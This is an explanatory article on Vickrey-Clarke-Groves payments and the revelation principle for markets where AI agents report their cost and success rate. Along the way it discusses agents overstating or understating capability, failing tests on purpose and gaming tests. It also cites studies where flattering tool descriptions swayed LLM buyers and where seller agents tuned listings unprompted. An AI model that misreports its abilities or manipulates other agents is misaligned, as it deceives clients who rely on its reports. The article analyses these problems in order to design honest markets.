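# Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payments and honest capability reporting by AI agents

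## The market, the reports and the basic terms

Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) payments are a rule from auction theory for paying participants who hold private information. The rule sets each participant's net gain equal to what its presence adds to the market's total gains, and under certain assumptions this makes an honest report its best choice. William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves developed the idea between 1961 and 1973, with human bidders in mind. Private information is now also a problem when AI agents sell their work. An agent here is an AI system, usually built around a large language model, that offers to do tasks for pay, such as summarising a contract, repairing a program or booking a trip. The buyer cannot see in advance how well an agent will do the task or what the work costs. The agent, or the person or firm that runs it, often knows more about both and may gain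 by misstating them.

### One task, three agents

In the simplest version of such a market, a client posts a task, and several agents each report their cost of doing it and their probability of success. A market operator collects the reports, assigns the task to one agent and works out who pays whom. Payments are made in tokens, a currency unrelated to the pieces of text, also called tokens, that language models process.

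Suppose the client values the finished task at 100 tokens and a failed attempt at nothing. Agents A, B and C are available, and each bears its full cost whether or not the attempt succeeds. An agent's capability here means its probability of success on this particular task, not some general level of skill. The surplus from hiring an agent is the client's expected value minus the cost of the work:

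surplus = (probability of success × 100) − cost

| Agent | Cost | Probability of success | Expected value to the client | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 0.5 | 50 | 30 |
| B | 30 | 0.9 | 90 | 60 |
| C | 40 | 0.95 | 95 | 55 |

B should get the task. An operator who considered only price would choose A, the cheapest agent, and lose 30 tokens of surplus, while one who considered only reliability would choose C, the most reliable, and lose 5. The operator therefore needs to know both price and reliability, and relies on the agents to report them.

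### What exists in late 2026

Parts of this market already operate. In June 2026 the cryptocurrency exchange OKX launched a marketplace where AI agents hire and pay each other, as PYMNTS's *OKX Launches Marketplace for AI Agents to Do Business* (2026) reported. It builds on OKX's earlier technology, which gives agents digital wallets and lasting identities and lets them pay in stablecoins, cryptocurrencies pegged to ordinary money. Elsewhere, agents find and pay each other through open protocols, which determine what information a buyer gets.

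Agent2Agent (A2A) is a protocol that lets one agent find another and hand it work. Google announced it in April 2025 and later passed it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. A provider publishes an Agent Card, a machine-readable file at a fixed path on its web host. According to the A2A documentation, the client's software reads the card to decide whether the agent suits a task. Most of the useful information is in the card's list of skills. *We Have All the Cards* (2026), a security study of the format, reports that each entry has an identifier, a name, a free-text description, optional tags and some sample requests. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, does a similar job for software tools. A provider's server lists each tool's name, description and the form of its inputs and outputs.

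Neither format has a field for B's 0.9 success rate. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) argues that an entry amounts to a yes-or-no assertion that the skill is present, with no field for how often a call succeeds, where accuracy falls off or what evidence supports the claim. A reliable agent and an overclaimer therefore publish the same advertisement. B's provider could write "succeeds nine times in ten" in the free-text description, but A's provider could write the same.

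The existing checks cover identity and format. A signature on an Agent Card shows who published it, but *We Have All the Cards* points out that a correctly signed card may still contain deceptive claims about capability. The official MCP registry requires publishers to prove that they own the account or domain under which they list a server, but leaves ratings and curation to other services, according to its documentation from Model Context Protocol. Google Cloud's registry compares each uploaded file with the public specification before indexing it, according to the documentation page *JSON schemas*. MCP servers can also label their tools, for instance as only reading data, but the project's own blog warns that an untrusted server can provide false labels (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

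Many agent cards fail even the format checks. Lane (2026), in *Most Published Agent Cards Are Not Actually A2A*, looked for cards on 22,341 web hosts listed in a catalogue of programming interfaces. Of the 20,185 hosts that answered, 65 providers served a card. Ten of those cards passed every structural check and 41 failed a hard requirement. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) reports that more than 150 organisations have adopted A2A. This may be consistent with Lane's findings, since a company can use the protocol internally without publishing a card. Lane still values the cards because only the provider can put one on its own host. A card therefore shows who made a claim, but not whether the claim is true.

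Payment protocols apply after the two sides have agreed terms. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* covers purchases that an AI shopping agent makes for a person, and it relies on two signed records called mandates. One proves to the merchant that the agent had authority to buy this particular basket, and the other proves to the payment firms that it had authority to pay. The specification does not cover catalogues or the details of the sale. In *SoK*, a survey of decentralised agent markets, Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2026) group AP2 with x402 and the Machine Payments Protocol as protocols that authorise payment without establishing that the work meets the agreed requirements. They also describe a matching gap at the start of a hire, where registration can confirm who a provider is but not necessarily whether it can do the job.

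An agent can be hired with a valid card, an authenticated registry entry and a properly authorised payment without anyone testing the capability claim that won it the work. Researchers have proposed trust layers that would attach evidence to such claims, but Albayaydh and Zhao observe that A2A and MCP themselves specify transport and discovery. Neither protocol makes honest reporting more profitable than misreporting.

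### Agent Exchange, a proposed auction platform

*Agent Exchange* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a market that would do more than pass messages. The market is modeled on real-time bidding, which auctions advertising space on a web page within a tenth of a second while the page loads.

Four components support the auction. A User-Side Platform turns a person's request into a structured task. For example, "develop a market entry strategy" becomes an objective, a subject area, a budget of $15, a limit of two hours and a required quality of 0.95. An Agent-Side Platform keeps a profile of each agent's abilities and past performance. Agent Hubs assemble teams of agents and bid on their behalf, and a Data Management Platform records who contributed what. The exchange broadcasts the task, collects the bids, scores them on price, quality, time and risk, and picks a winner. In the paper's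 illustration, three hubs compete to arrange an urgent business trip to Beijing, and each bid includes a travel cost and a success rate of between 85 and 95 per cent, the same two kinds of number that A, B and C report.

Where a task needs a team, the exchange looks for the set of agents S with the largest value of

p(S) × v(S) − c(S)

where p(S) is the team's probability of success, v(S) the expected value it delivers and c(S) its total cost. For a single agent and a task worth 100 tokens this is the surplus in the table above, and the exchange would choose B.

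Yang and colleagues want a market in which agents have no incentive to misrepresent their capabilities or overstate their costs. They propose benchmark tests, reviews by other agents, comparison of past claims with past results, and an auction in which the payment equals the second-highest composite score plus a small increment. They give no proof that these measures make honest reporting an agent's best strategy. Their simulation, 1,350 runs with agent profiles drawn from ten real MCP servers, assumes that every claim is truthful, so it provides no evidence of how the auction would perform when agents misreport. It also infers each agent's abilities by matching keywords against the server's own tool descriptions, so a provider who added the right words would have scored higher without improving anything. The average quality of the work barely differed between the five ways of assigning tasks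 (0.929 for random choice, 0.934 for the auction, 0.939 for the best).

### Why a report might be false

If the operator takes every report at face value, an agent can win work by overstating its ability. A's honest surplus is 30, but claiming any probability of success above 0.8 raises its apparent surplus above B's 60. If A claims 0.95, it appears to offer a surplus of 75, gets the task, and then fails half the time. A's owner loses nothing by this if the payment doesn't depend on the result. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) describes the malicious version, in which an agent advertises a high-value skill such as financial advice just to attract traffic.

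There is good evidence that language models acting as buyers reward unsupported praise in a tool's description. *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025) tested the effect of changing only the description. Adding one sentence, which called the tool the most effective for its purpose and urged its use whenever possible, raised its usage more than sevenfold compared with identical tools, both with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Combining edits raised usage more than elevenfold. Those models are now old, but *Advertising to Agents* (2026) found a related weakness in agents, which gave checkable claims no more weight than empty praise. A warning in their instructions changed the behaviour of only one model in five.

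In *Toolflation* (2026), AI agents acting as sellers wrote listings for real tools under a neutral instruction that did not ask them to promote anything. They still tuned their descriptions to win over AI buyers, which distorted the market.

A false cost report affects the price. If the operator pays the winner its reported cost, B does better to report 34 than its true cost of 30. Its apparent surplus falls to 56, still ahead of C's 55, and its owner makes a profit of 4 tokens. If B had reported 36, it would have lost the job to C, so to profit from overstating its cost, B has to guess what its competitors will report.

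An agent can have reason to understate its ability, even though this makes it less attractive. Suppose the client claims compensation whenever an agent's record falls short of its promise. B can then promise 0.86 instead of 0.9, still win with an apparent surplus of 56, and leave itself some room for bad luck. Or B's owner may want to keep it free for a better-paid job elsewhere. If B reports 0.6, the task goes to C and B doesn't have to refuse it.

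### The vocabulary of mechanism design

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies which rules produce good outcomes when participants know things the rule-maker does not. A participant's private information is its *type*. B's type is the pair (30, 0.9), and B's report is whatever pair it chooses to send.

A *mechanism* is a rule that turns reports into an assignment of tasks and a set of payments. One example is "Give the task to the agent with the lowest reported cost, and pay it that cost." This mechanism is a poor one for this client because it picks A when the reports are honest.

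Predicting what a participant will report requires an assumption about what it wants. The usual assumption is *quasi-linear utility*, which means that a participant's utility equals the value of the outcome to it plus the money it receives. For an agent that does the work, the value of the outcome is minus its cost. If B does the task at a cost of 30 tokens and receives 42, its utility is −30 + 42 = 12. Quasi-linearity is a strong assumption because it makes a token worth the same to a participant that has ten as to one that has ten thousand.

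A *dominant strategy* is one that is best whatever the others do. Suppose the operator offers a flat 35 tokens and draws lots among the agents that declare a cost below 35. Whatever the other agents declare, B, with a cost of 30, does best to enter the draw, and C, with a cost of 40, does best to stay out. Economists call a mechanism *truthful* or *strategy-proof* when, as here, honesty is a dominant strategy for every agent. This mechanism is still not a good one for the task, because A also enters the draw and gets the job half the time.

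*Individual rationality* means that no honest participant expects to lose by taking part. Sun and colleagues include penalties and non-payment in this expectation, which matters for an agent that sometimes fails. For example, suppose B is offered a fee of 32 tokens, payable only on success, for work that costs it 30. B succeeds nine times in ten, so it expects to receive 28.8 tokens and would do better not to take part.

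*Budget balance* requires the operator to collect at least as much as it pays out. If the client pays 35 tokens and the agent is due 40, someone must supply the other 5.

### Owner and model

All of these definitions treat the participant as a single party that knows its type, chooses its report and benefits from the payment. In an agent market, at least two parties share those roles. The owner of B, a person or a firm, selects the language model, writes its instructions, pays for the computing and normally keeps the tokens B earns. The model does the work and usually writes the report, such as B's reported cost of 30 and success probability of 0.9. An owner can write an Agent Card by hand, but in *Toolflation* the models wrote the listings, and a person has no time to write a bid in an auction that closes in a fraction of a second. Whether tokens mean anything to the model is a separate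 question from what they are worth to the owner.

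## How VCG payments reward an honest cost report

In the simplest case, we treat each owner and its model as a single participant that wants tokens, and leave aside what tokens mean to the model. We also assume that A, B and C are all certain to succeed. The operator knows that the client values the finished task at 100 tokens and will pay whatever the agents are due. Only the agents' costs are private, at 20 tokens for A, 30 for B and 40 for C. A should do the work because its cost is lowest, which gives a surplus of 80 tokens.

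### Vickrey's second-price rule

Buyers usually award a contract to the lowest bidder and pay the amount of the bid. In *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* (1961), Vickrey analysed the guesswork this creates for a bidder that wants to ask for more than its cost, as B did earlier.

Vickrey's remedy was to have the second-best bid set the price. He worked this out for a sale, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. He suggested the same change for contracts, where the lowest bidder would win and be paid the second-lowest bid. If B and C bid their true costs of 30 and 40, A's results are as follows.

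| A's bid | Winner | Price | A's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A | 30 | 10 |
| 20 (honest) | A | 30 | 10 |
| 25 | A | 30 | 10 |
| 35 | B | 35 | 0 |

A's bid affects whether it wins, but not what it receives if it does. If A bids 35, B gets the job, A loses its profit of 10, and the surplus falls from 80 to 70. The bids of 10 and 25 do no harm here, but A can't know that when it bids. Neither misreport can ever earn A more than an honest bid, and either can earn it less. If B had bid 23, a bid of 25 would have lost A the job and 3 tokens of profit. If B had bid 15, a bid of 10 would have won A the job at a price of 15, for work that costs it 20.

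Vickrey also pointed out that bidders no longer have to study the market. Each one only needs to work out its own value for the job, which saves effort and may attract more bidders.

Vickrey considered and rejected paying the winner the third-lowest bid. That price might seem more generous to the agents, but it would give them a reason to misreport their costs. B could bid 15, undercut A and collect C's 40 for work that costs B 30.

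### From one task to many

With several tasks, the second price is less clear. Suppose the client has two identical tasks, each worth 100 tokens, and each agent can take only one. A and B should do them. An operator might pay each winner the next bid up, so that A receives B's bid of 30 and B receives C's bid of 40. A then does better to bid 35, because it ranks behind B but still wins a task and receives 40 instead of 30.

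The VCG rule avoids this, and it applies to any number of tasks and participants. The operator first chooses the assignment with the highest total reported surplus. It then pays each agent

payment = (the others' surplus under the chosen assignment) − (the best surplus the others could reach without this agent)

"The others" includes the client. With one task, the others' surplus when A works is the client's 100, since B and C are idle. Without A, B would do the task, and the others' best surplus would be 100 − 30 = 70. A therefore receives 100 − 70 = 30, which is the second-lowest bid. For B, both terms are 80 because A does the task whether or not B is there, so B receives nothing. A's profit of 10 is the difference between the total surplus with A (80) and without it (70).

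With two tasks, the others' surplus when A works is 200 − 30 = 170. Without A, B and C would do the tasks, for a surplus of 130, so A receives 170 − 130 = 40. The same calculation for B gives 180 − 140 = 40. Both winners receive C's bid, so A no longer gains by changing places with B.

Vickrey had already found this common price for identical items. He also described how to pay suppliers that can each produce many units and report a schedule of costs. For its tenth unit, a supplier would receive the market price that would have resulted if it had supplied only ten.

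The general rule came from work on different problems. Clarke (1971), in *Multipart Pricing of Public Goods*, wanted to stop people from understating how much they value things that everyone shares. He charged each person a fixed amount that their own report can't change, plus a variable amount that depends on the demand everyone else has reported. Groves (1973), in *Incentives in Teams*, studied a company whose head allocates resources based on reports from division managers. Each manager receives the division's own profit, plus what the head expects the other divisions to earn, minus a constant.

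Groves's formula allows any subtraction that the participant's own report does not affect. If the operator subtracted nothing, honesty would still be optimal, but A would receive 100 tokens and B and C 80 each, so the client would pay 260 tokens for a task worth 100. The standard choice now is to subtract the best the others could achieve without that participant, which reduces the three payments to 30, 0 and 0.

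### The proof

Take any agent and call it i. Let v(x) be its true value for an assignment x, which is minus its cost if it works and zero if it doesn't. Let R(x) be the total value that everyone else has reported for x, and let H be the best total the others could reach without i. If the operator chooses the assignment x\*, agent i receives R(x\*) − H, so

utility of i = v(x\*) + R(x\*) − H

Adding money to value in this way requires quasi-linear utility.

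Nothing that i reports can change H, so i does best when the operator chooses the assignment with the largest v(x) + R(x). The operator chooses the assignment with the largest total of *reported* values, which is i's report plus R(x). If i reports v honestly, the two totals are the same, and the operator picks the assignment that is best for i. A false report cannot lead to a better one. This step requires exact optimisation, because the operator must find the assignment with the largest total.

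The argument holds whatever the other agents report, so honest reporting is a dominant strategy. The operator also doesn't need to estimate how likely different costs are.

The proof also assumes private values, which means v depends on what i knows and not on what other agents know. Suppose the contract to be summarised has missing pages that will make the work harder, and only C has noticed. A then can't work out its own cost, because what it should report depends on information that C holds. A claim about ability falls outside the proof for a related reason, since the client's value depends on whether the claim is true.

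An honest agent i never loses by taking part. The operator could always leave i idle, so the best total with i is at least as large as the best total without it, and the difference is i's utility.

Groves proved only that honesty is best for each manager when the others are honest too. Holmström (1979), in *Groves' Scheme on Restricted Domains*, credits the dominant-strategy result to a 1975 paper by Groves and Martin Loeb, and notes that Clarke had proved it earlier for cases where a single number describes each person's preferences. The proof above follows Holmström's version.

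### Whether other payments would work

Laffont and Green (1977), in *Characterization of Satisfactory Mechanisms for the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods*, showed that any mechanism that always makes an efficient choice and makes honesty a dominant strategy must use Groves's payment formula. An operator who wants to pay less while keeping both properties can therefore change only the amount subtracted.

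Their proof allowed participants to have almost any preferences, which left open whether an operator with some prior knowledge could do better. Holmström showed that most such knowledge doesn't help. His result covers any set of possible types in which one type can change gradually into any other without leaving the set. This includes the case where A's cost may be any number between 0 and 100, so only Groves payments work there.

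Uniqueness can fail when the possible types are separate points. Suppose the operator knows that every agent's cost is 20, 30 or 40, and gives the job to B if A and B tie. B reports 30. A wins only by reporting 20, and the VCG payment is 30. But the operator could pay A 21 instead. With a cost of 20, A still prefers to win and earn 1 token, and with a cost of 30 or 40 it would lose money by claiming 20. Honesty remains optimal and the client saves 9 tokens. Costs might be limited to a few known values if every agent ran on one of a few models with published prices and used a predictable amount of computing. Once costs also depend on how long an agent works or how often it retries, they spread over a continuous range and Holmström's result applies again.

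In most markets, then, an operator that wants to pay less than the Groves formula allows must accept a less efficient assignment or a weaker guarantee of honesty.

### When the operator cannot find the best assignment

Choosing among three bids is easy, but the number of possible assignments grows quickly with the number of tasks and agents, so an operator may settle for a fast method that usually finds a good one. Nisan and Ronen (2011), in *Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms*, showed that honest reporting is then generally no longer guaranteed to be an agent's best strategy, even if the operator applies the VCG payment formula correctly.

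Suppose the client wants one contract summarised and another translated. Each job is worth 100 tokens, and each agent can take one.

| Agent | Cost of the summary | Cost of the translation |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 25 |
| B | 30 | 70 |
| C | 40 | 80 |

An operator who fills the jobs in order, giving each to the cheapest agent still free, assigns the summary to A and the translation to B, at a total cost of 90. The lowest-cost assignment gives the summary to B and the translation to A, at a total cost of 55.

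Suppose the operator now computes VCG payments, using its quick method for both terms of the formula. If A is honest, it receives 40 tokens and makes a profit of 20. If A claims that the summary would cost it 35, the operator gives the summary to B and the translation to A. A then receives 80 tokens and makes a profit of 55. A gains 35 tokens by misreporting, which equals the cost that the quick method wasted when A was honest.

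This follows from the equation in the proof. A's utility is still the total surplus minus an amount A can't change, so A gains by steering the operator towards a better assignment. As Nisan and Ronen note, this is the only reason to lie in such a mechanism. The lie improves the assignment in this example, but A has to know the other agents' costs to find it. If B could translate for 28 tokens, the quick method would have found the best assignment, and the same false claim would have lowered A's utility by 7 tokens. There is no longer a report that is best whatever the others do, and when several agents try to correct the operator at once, the outcome is hard to predict.

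Nisan and Ronen proved that, for a large class of cost-minimising problems, a mechanism with VCG payments is truthful only if its assignments are always optimal or sometimes arbitrarily bad, so better shortcuts don't solve the problem. Their argument starts from a case in which a truthful mechanism misses the best assignment. They then raise one agent's costs for all the work that the best assignment does not give it. If the mechanism now found the best assignment, the agent would have had a reason to exaggerate its costs in the original case, so a truthful mechanism must still miss the best assignment. Repeating this for every agent makes all the other assignments arbitrarily expensive, while the cost of the best one stays the same. The proof requires costs with no upper limit, so it doesn't quite fit a client that would never pay more than 100 tokens for a job.

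The theorem rules out perfect honesty, but the same equation implies that an agent can gain no more by lying than the surplus that the operator's method loses when the agent is honest. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (Landolt, Maddux and colleagues, 2026) gives a guarantee of this kind for a setting in which participants can't state their costs as numbers. The operator asks each participant to compare pairs of assignments, estimates costs from the answers and applies VCG payments to the estimates. With high probability, the most that anyone can gain by answering strategically is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions, so asking four times as many questions roughly halves it.

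Even if the operator's method loses only a small percentage of the total surplus, an agent's possible gain from lying can be large relative to its normal profit. In a market of a hundred similar agents, each might add about 1 per cent to the total surplus and earn about that much. If the method loses 5 per cent, the limit on what one agent could gain by lying is about five times its normal profit.

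Nisan and Ronen describe two ways to deal with hard problems. First, an operator can fix a limited list of permitted assignments in advance, such as those that give a whole batch of tasks to one agent, and optimise exactly over that list. Honesty is then a dominant strategy, but the best assignment may not be on the list. Second, the operator can let agents appeal. Each agent reports its type and suggests other inputs for the operator's method, and the operator checks whether they lead to a better result. An agent that has thought of a profitable lie can then submit it as an appeal and keep its report honest. This gives agents a good reason to be honest, but it does not make honesty a dominant strategy in the strict sense.

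### Which assignments an operator can solve exactly

Many task markets need neither device. The operator only has to compare bids for a single task, or sort them for identical tasks. If the tasks differ but each agent takes at most one, as with the summary and the translation, finding the best match is a standard problem that computers solve quickly even for thousands of agents. They can also quickly find the cheapest chain of agents through a fixed series of steps, which is a form of the standard shortest-path problem. To calculate the payments, the operator has to solve the problem again without each winner in turn.

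Finding the best allocation becomes hard when agents care about combinations. In a combinatorial auction, where bidders can name a separate value for every bundle of items, the problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. Even a fairly loose approximation is hard to guarantee. Choosing a team, as Agent Exchange would, can be as hard. An operator that checked every possible team would have to consider 1,023 teams with ten agents and more than a billion with thirty.

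Markets in which many agents compete for shared capacity fall between these extremes. Lovén, Saleh and colleagues (2026) asked in *Agentic Service Markets Across the Computing Continuum* when a fast method is also exact in such a market. Their agents are buyers that report how much a service is worth to them. For example, an agent that watches for traffic accidents needs both camera footage processed at street level and a large model running in the cloud. The services share machines, and the pattern of sharing determines whether a fast method is exact.

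Suppose one agent wants a transcription worth 8 tokens, another wants a translation worth 10 and a third wants a summary worth 7. Transcription and translation share a machine with room for one job, and all three services share a network link with room for two. The simplest method, called greedy, accepts the most valuable request first, then the next most valuable that still fits. Here it accepts the translation, rejects the transcription because the machine is full, and accepts the summary, for a total of 17 tokens, the highest possible.

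In another arrangement, one machine handles transcription and translation, another handles translation and summaries, and each has room for one job. A translation needs both machines. The greedy method accepts the translation, valued at 10, which leaves no room for the transcription and the summary, although together they are worth 15. With VCG payments based on the greedy method, the agent that wants the transcription does better by claiming a value of 11. It then gets its transcription and pays 3, for a net gain of 5.

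In the first arrangement the limits are nested, meaning that any two groups of services, each with its own shared limit, are either separate or one inside the other. In the second, the groups overlap but neither contains the other. Nested limits produce a *polymatroid*, a system of capacity limits with diminishing returns, in which the more capacity a group of services already uses, the less room there is for anything added. Jack Edmonds proved that the greedy method always finds the maximum sum of values on a polymatroid. With VCG payments, the greedy method is also truthful.

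Lovén and colleagues tested this in simulation. They compared two nested networks with a third that added a single link to one of them, making two groups overlap. Under heavy load, the greedy method missed the best allocation in 14.7 per cent of rounds on the overlapping network and in none on the nested ones. Even the worst of 2,000 rounds reached 95 per cent of the best possible value. They then searched for profitable lies at twenty levels of competition for capacity and found none on the nested networks. On the overlapping network, they found profitable lies at each of the thirteen levels where the greedy method fell short, and at none of the other seven. The payment formula was the same throughout, so this is good evidence that honesty depended on exact optimisation.

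Without VCG payments, nested limits did not always prevent agents from gaining by lying. The same study also used a market that adjusts prices in steps until demand roughly matches supply. In that market, agents on one of the nested networks could gain by lying at twelve of the twenty levels, usually by overstating their values by 10 to 30 per cent.

When limits overlap, an operator can use a slower exact method if one is practical. Lovén and colleagues propose instead that an intermediary offer only part of the available capacity, chosen so that the limits on that part are nested. This made the greedy method exact again on the overlapping network, but the market accepted about a fifth less demand. The remedy resembles Nisan and Ronen's list of permitted assignments, which also gives up some opportunities.

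The simulation covers only buyers and sets the sellers' costs to zero, but the same structure also helps a client that is hiring. Suppose a client wants five independent reviews of a contract and will accept at most two from agents built on the same language model. These limits are nested, so the operator can minimize total cost by hiring the cheapest acceptable agent at each step. If the client also accepts at most two agents from the same cloud provider, the groups can overlap. This method may then miss the cheapest set, and the operator needs a slower exact method to keep honest reporting optimal.

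## What the revelation principle guarantees and when it fails

Under VCG, each agent reports its type. A client could instead hold several rounds of bidding, negotiate privately with each agent or require a warranty. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) lists bonuses, warranties and consumer protection law among the remedies for hidden information, and each has many variants. The revelation principle lets a designer consider all such rules at once, because any outcome that a mechanism achieves in equilibrium can also be achieved by one in which agents report their types honestly.

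### The principle and its proof

Economists call a mechanism *direct* if participants do nothing but report their types. Allan Gibbard formulated the first version of the revelation principle in 1973. Under this version, if every participant has a dominant strategy in some mechanism, however complicated, then there is a direct mechanism that produces the same outcomes and makes honesty a dominant strategy.

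The second version applies to Bayesian equilibria, in which each participant's strategy is best on average, given the others' strategies and its beliefs about their types. If a mechanism has such an equilibrium, some direct mechanism has an honest equilibrium with the same outcomes. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), Roger Myerson and several other economists reached this version independently around the end of the 1970s. Myerson later extended it to participants who also take hidden actions, such as working carelessly.

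In the proof, the operator plays each agent's strategy for it. Suppose again that A, B and C are certain to succeed, and that the client starts at a price of 100 tokens and lowers it until only one agent is left. Each agent does best to stay in until the price reaches its cost. C leaves at 40 and B at 30, so A gets the job for 30. The operator could replace this auction with a form on which each agent writes its cost, and have software stay in for the agent until the price reaches that cost. Honest agents get the same result, and the form is now Vickrey's second-price rule. Endriss (2006), in *Mechanism Design*, calls the software's step a filter between the agent's report and the original auction.

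Let s(t) be the message that an agent of type t sends in the original mechanism. If the agent reports some other type t′ in the direct mechanism, the operator acts as if the agent had sent s(t′). The agent could have sent s(t′) in the original mechanism, but it did at least as well by sending s(t), so it gains nothing from the false report.

### What the principle leaves to the designer

The revelation principle does not guarantee that agents will report their types honestly whenever an operator asks for them. Suppose only A and B compete, and each believes the other's cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100. The lowest bidder wins and is paid its bid. In equilibrium, each agent bids halfway between its cost and 100, so A, whose cost is 20, bids 60, and B, whose cost is 30, bids 65. If the operator relabels the bid "your true cost" and changes nothing else, A will still report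 60.

The version of this auction that elicits honest reports needs a different payment. The operator works out from A's report of 20 that A would have bid 60, and pays 60. If B is honest, A's prospects are as follows.

| A's report | Payment if A wins | Chance of winning | A's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55 | 0.9 | 31.5 |
| 20 (honest) | 60 | 0.8 | 32 |
| 30 | 65 | 0.7 | 31.5 |

Honesty is best here only because the payment rule fits the agents' beliefs. If both agents know that costs never exceed 80, and the operator doesn't, A does better by reporting 10. In the original auction, the agents would have adjusted their bids. *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle* (2026) finds that when the designer doesn't know the distribution of types, the principle holds only if an agent of a given type has the same beliefs about the others under every distribution the designer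 considers possible. VCG payments avoid this problem because honesty is best whatever an agent believes.

A second limitation is that the principle guarantees one good equilibrium but does not rule out bad ones. Under the second-price rule, suppose B bids 0 while A and C bid 100. B gets the job and receives 100 tokens, and neither A nor C can gain by changing its bid alone. The surplus is 70 instead of 80. From 1977 on, Eric Maskin looked for mechanisms in which every equilibrium is good, in work known as implementation theory.

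The principle is most useful for showing what can't be achieved. If no honest direct mechanism achieves some aim, no auction or negotiation achieves it in equilibrium either. Where Holmström's result applies, an operator therefore can't avoid the Groves formula by adding rounds of bargaining, unless it gives up the best assignment or dominant strategies.

### An operator that reacts to what it learns

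The proof assumes that the operator keeps to its rule. Agents may stop reporting honestly if the operator breaks the rule, or even if it follows the rule for today's job but can choose a new one tomorrow.

Suppose A honestly reports its cost of 20 under the second-price rule and receives 30, for a profit of 10. The next day the operator has a similar job. It now knows A's cost and offers 21, take it or leave it, so A's total profit over the two days is 11. If A had reported 29 on the first day, it would still have won and received 30. The operator would then have offered 30 on the second day, and A's total profit would have been 20. Reporting 29 is risky because A doesn't know B's cost, but honesty is no longer a dominant strategy.

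Bester and Strausz (2001), in *Contracting with Imperfect Commitment and the Revelation Principle*, show that part of the principle still holds for a single agent when the operator can't fully commit. The operator may still do best with a direct mechanism in which honesty is one of the agent's optimal strategies, but the agent may not always report honestly. A might sometimes report 29 when its cost is 20, so the operator would be unsure what a report of 29 means. Evans and Reiche, in *Imperfect Commitment and the Revelation Principle*, show that this result does not extend to settings where more than one agent has private information, such as a market with A, B and C.

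*Mechanism Design with Limited Commitment* (Doval and Skreta, 2018) proposes controlling what the operator learns. The agent reports its type to the mechanism in private, and the mechanism releases only an outcome and a belief about the type. For A, the release might be "cost below 30". This makes honest reporting possible again, but the design must also account for the operator's later temptation. The model also has only one agent, and the operator must at least commit to each period's rule.

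This condition is harder to meet with AI agents because the same agent may do thousands of similar jobs for one operator, and a single honest report could lower its price on all of them.

### Agents that deal with several markets

The principle also assumes that the agents face only one mechanism. Suppose B can take only one job today, and another market offers it 45 tokens for work that costs it 30. B would give up a profit of 15 by working here, so it needs at least 45 here too. B's best report now depends on the other market's offer as well as its own cost and skill.

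Economists study the case of one agent and several principals under the name *common agency*. *Common Agency with Non-Delegation or Imperfect Commitment* (2023) describes what B knows about rival offers as market information, and explains that a mechanism can't use this information if B reports only its type. Having B report market information as well leads to a regress. *Robust Equilibria in General Competing Mechanism Games* (2021) points out that one operator's mechanism may depend on a competitor's, which depends on the first, and so on. These dependencies can change prices, because operators can use their mechanisms to punish a rival that breaks a collusive arrangement.

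A menu avoids the regress when several operators deal with one agent. An operator could offer B 35 tokens for a job due next week or 50 for one due today, and let it choose. B's choice reflects its costs and outside offers without B having to describe either. Martimort and Stole (2001) showed in *The Revelation and Delegation Principles in Common Agency Games* that such menus can replace direct mechanisms in the analysis of these markets.

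AI agents are likely to break this condition routinely. An owner can list the same agent in many marketplaces at little cost, and neither A2A nor MCP limits an agent to a single marketplace.

### Claims that only some agents can make

The proof also assumes that an agent of any type can send any report. This is true when agents describe themselves on an Agent Card, but if they are tested, a weak agent may be unable to produce a strong agent's score. Economists call this restriction on reports *partial verification*. Green and Laffont (1986), in *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design*, worked out when the revelation principle still holds under it.

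The following example combines their pattern of possible reports with a choice between accepting and rejecting. *Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification* (Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer, 2021) uses this choice to explain the failure. Every agent wants to be accepted, but the operator wants to accept types 2 and 3 and reject type 1.

| True type | Can present as | Operator's aim | Result if the operator accepts only a 3 |
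|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 or 2 | reject | rejected |
| 2 | 2 or 3 | accept | presents as 3, accepted |
| 3 | 3 | accept | presents as 3, accepted |

The operator achieves its aim by accepting only agents that present as 3, but this works only because type 2 misrepresents itself. In an honest direct mechanism, type 2 would present as 2, and the operator would have to accept it. Type 1 would then present as 2 and be accepted too. If the operator instead rejects anyone who presents as 2, type 2 goes back to presenting as 3, so no honest direct mechanism achieves the aim.

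The simulation argument fails at the step where the operator reads a report of 2 and acts as if the agent had presented as 3. Type 1 can report 2, so the operator would treat it as if it had presented as 3, even though it could not have done so.

Zhang and colleagues restate the general condition for agents that all want the same outcomes. The revelation principle holds if and only if misreporting is *transitive*, meaning that if type 1 can pass as type 2 and type 2 can pass as type 3, then type 1 can also pass as type 3. They prove that without transitivity, finding the operator's best mechanism is NP-hard, even when the only outcomes are acceptance and rejection.

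Most ability tests limit overstatement but not understatement, because an agent can fail on purpose but can't easily pass without the skill. If agent C can imitate B's score and B can imitate A's, then C can imitate A's. Misreporting is therefore transitive, and the revelation principle still holds. If the test is reliable, the operator only has to make sure that no agent gains by understating its ability.

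The revelation principle can fail when agents can exaggerate slightly. Practice on leaked questions might lift an agent by one grade but not by two, as in the example. Repeated attempts also weaken a test. Suppose a pass requires 8 successes in 10 trial tasks, and B passes 93 per cent of the time and A about 5 per cent. If A's owner can take the test ten times and submit the best result, A's chance rises to 43 per cent. Requiring 16 successes in 20 tasks would reduce A's chance over ten attempts to about 6 per cent.

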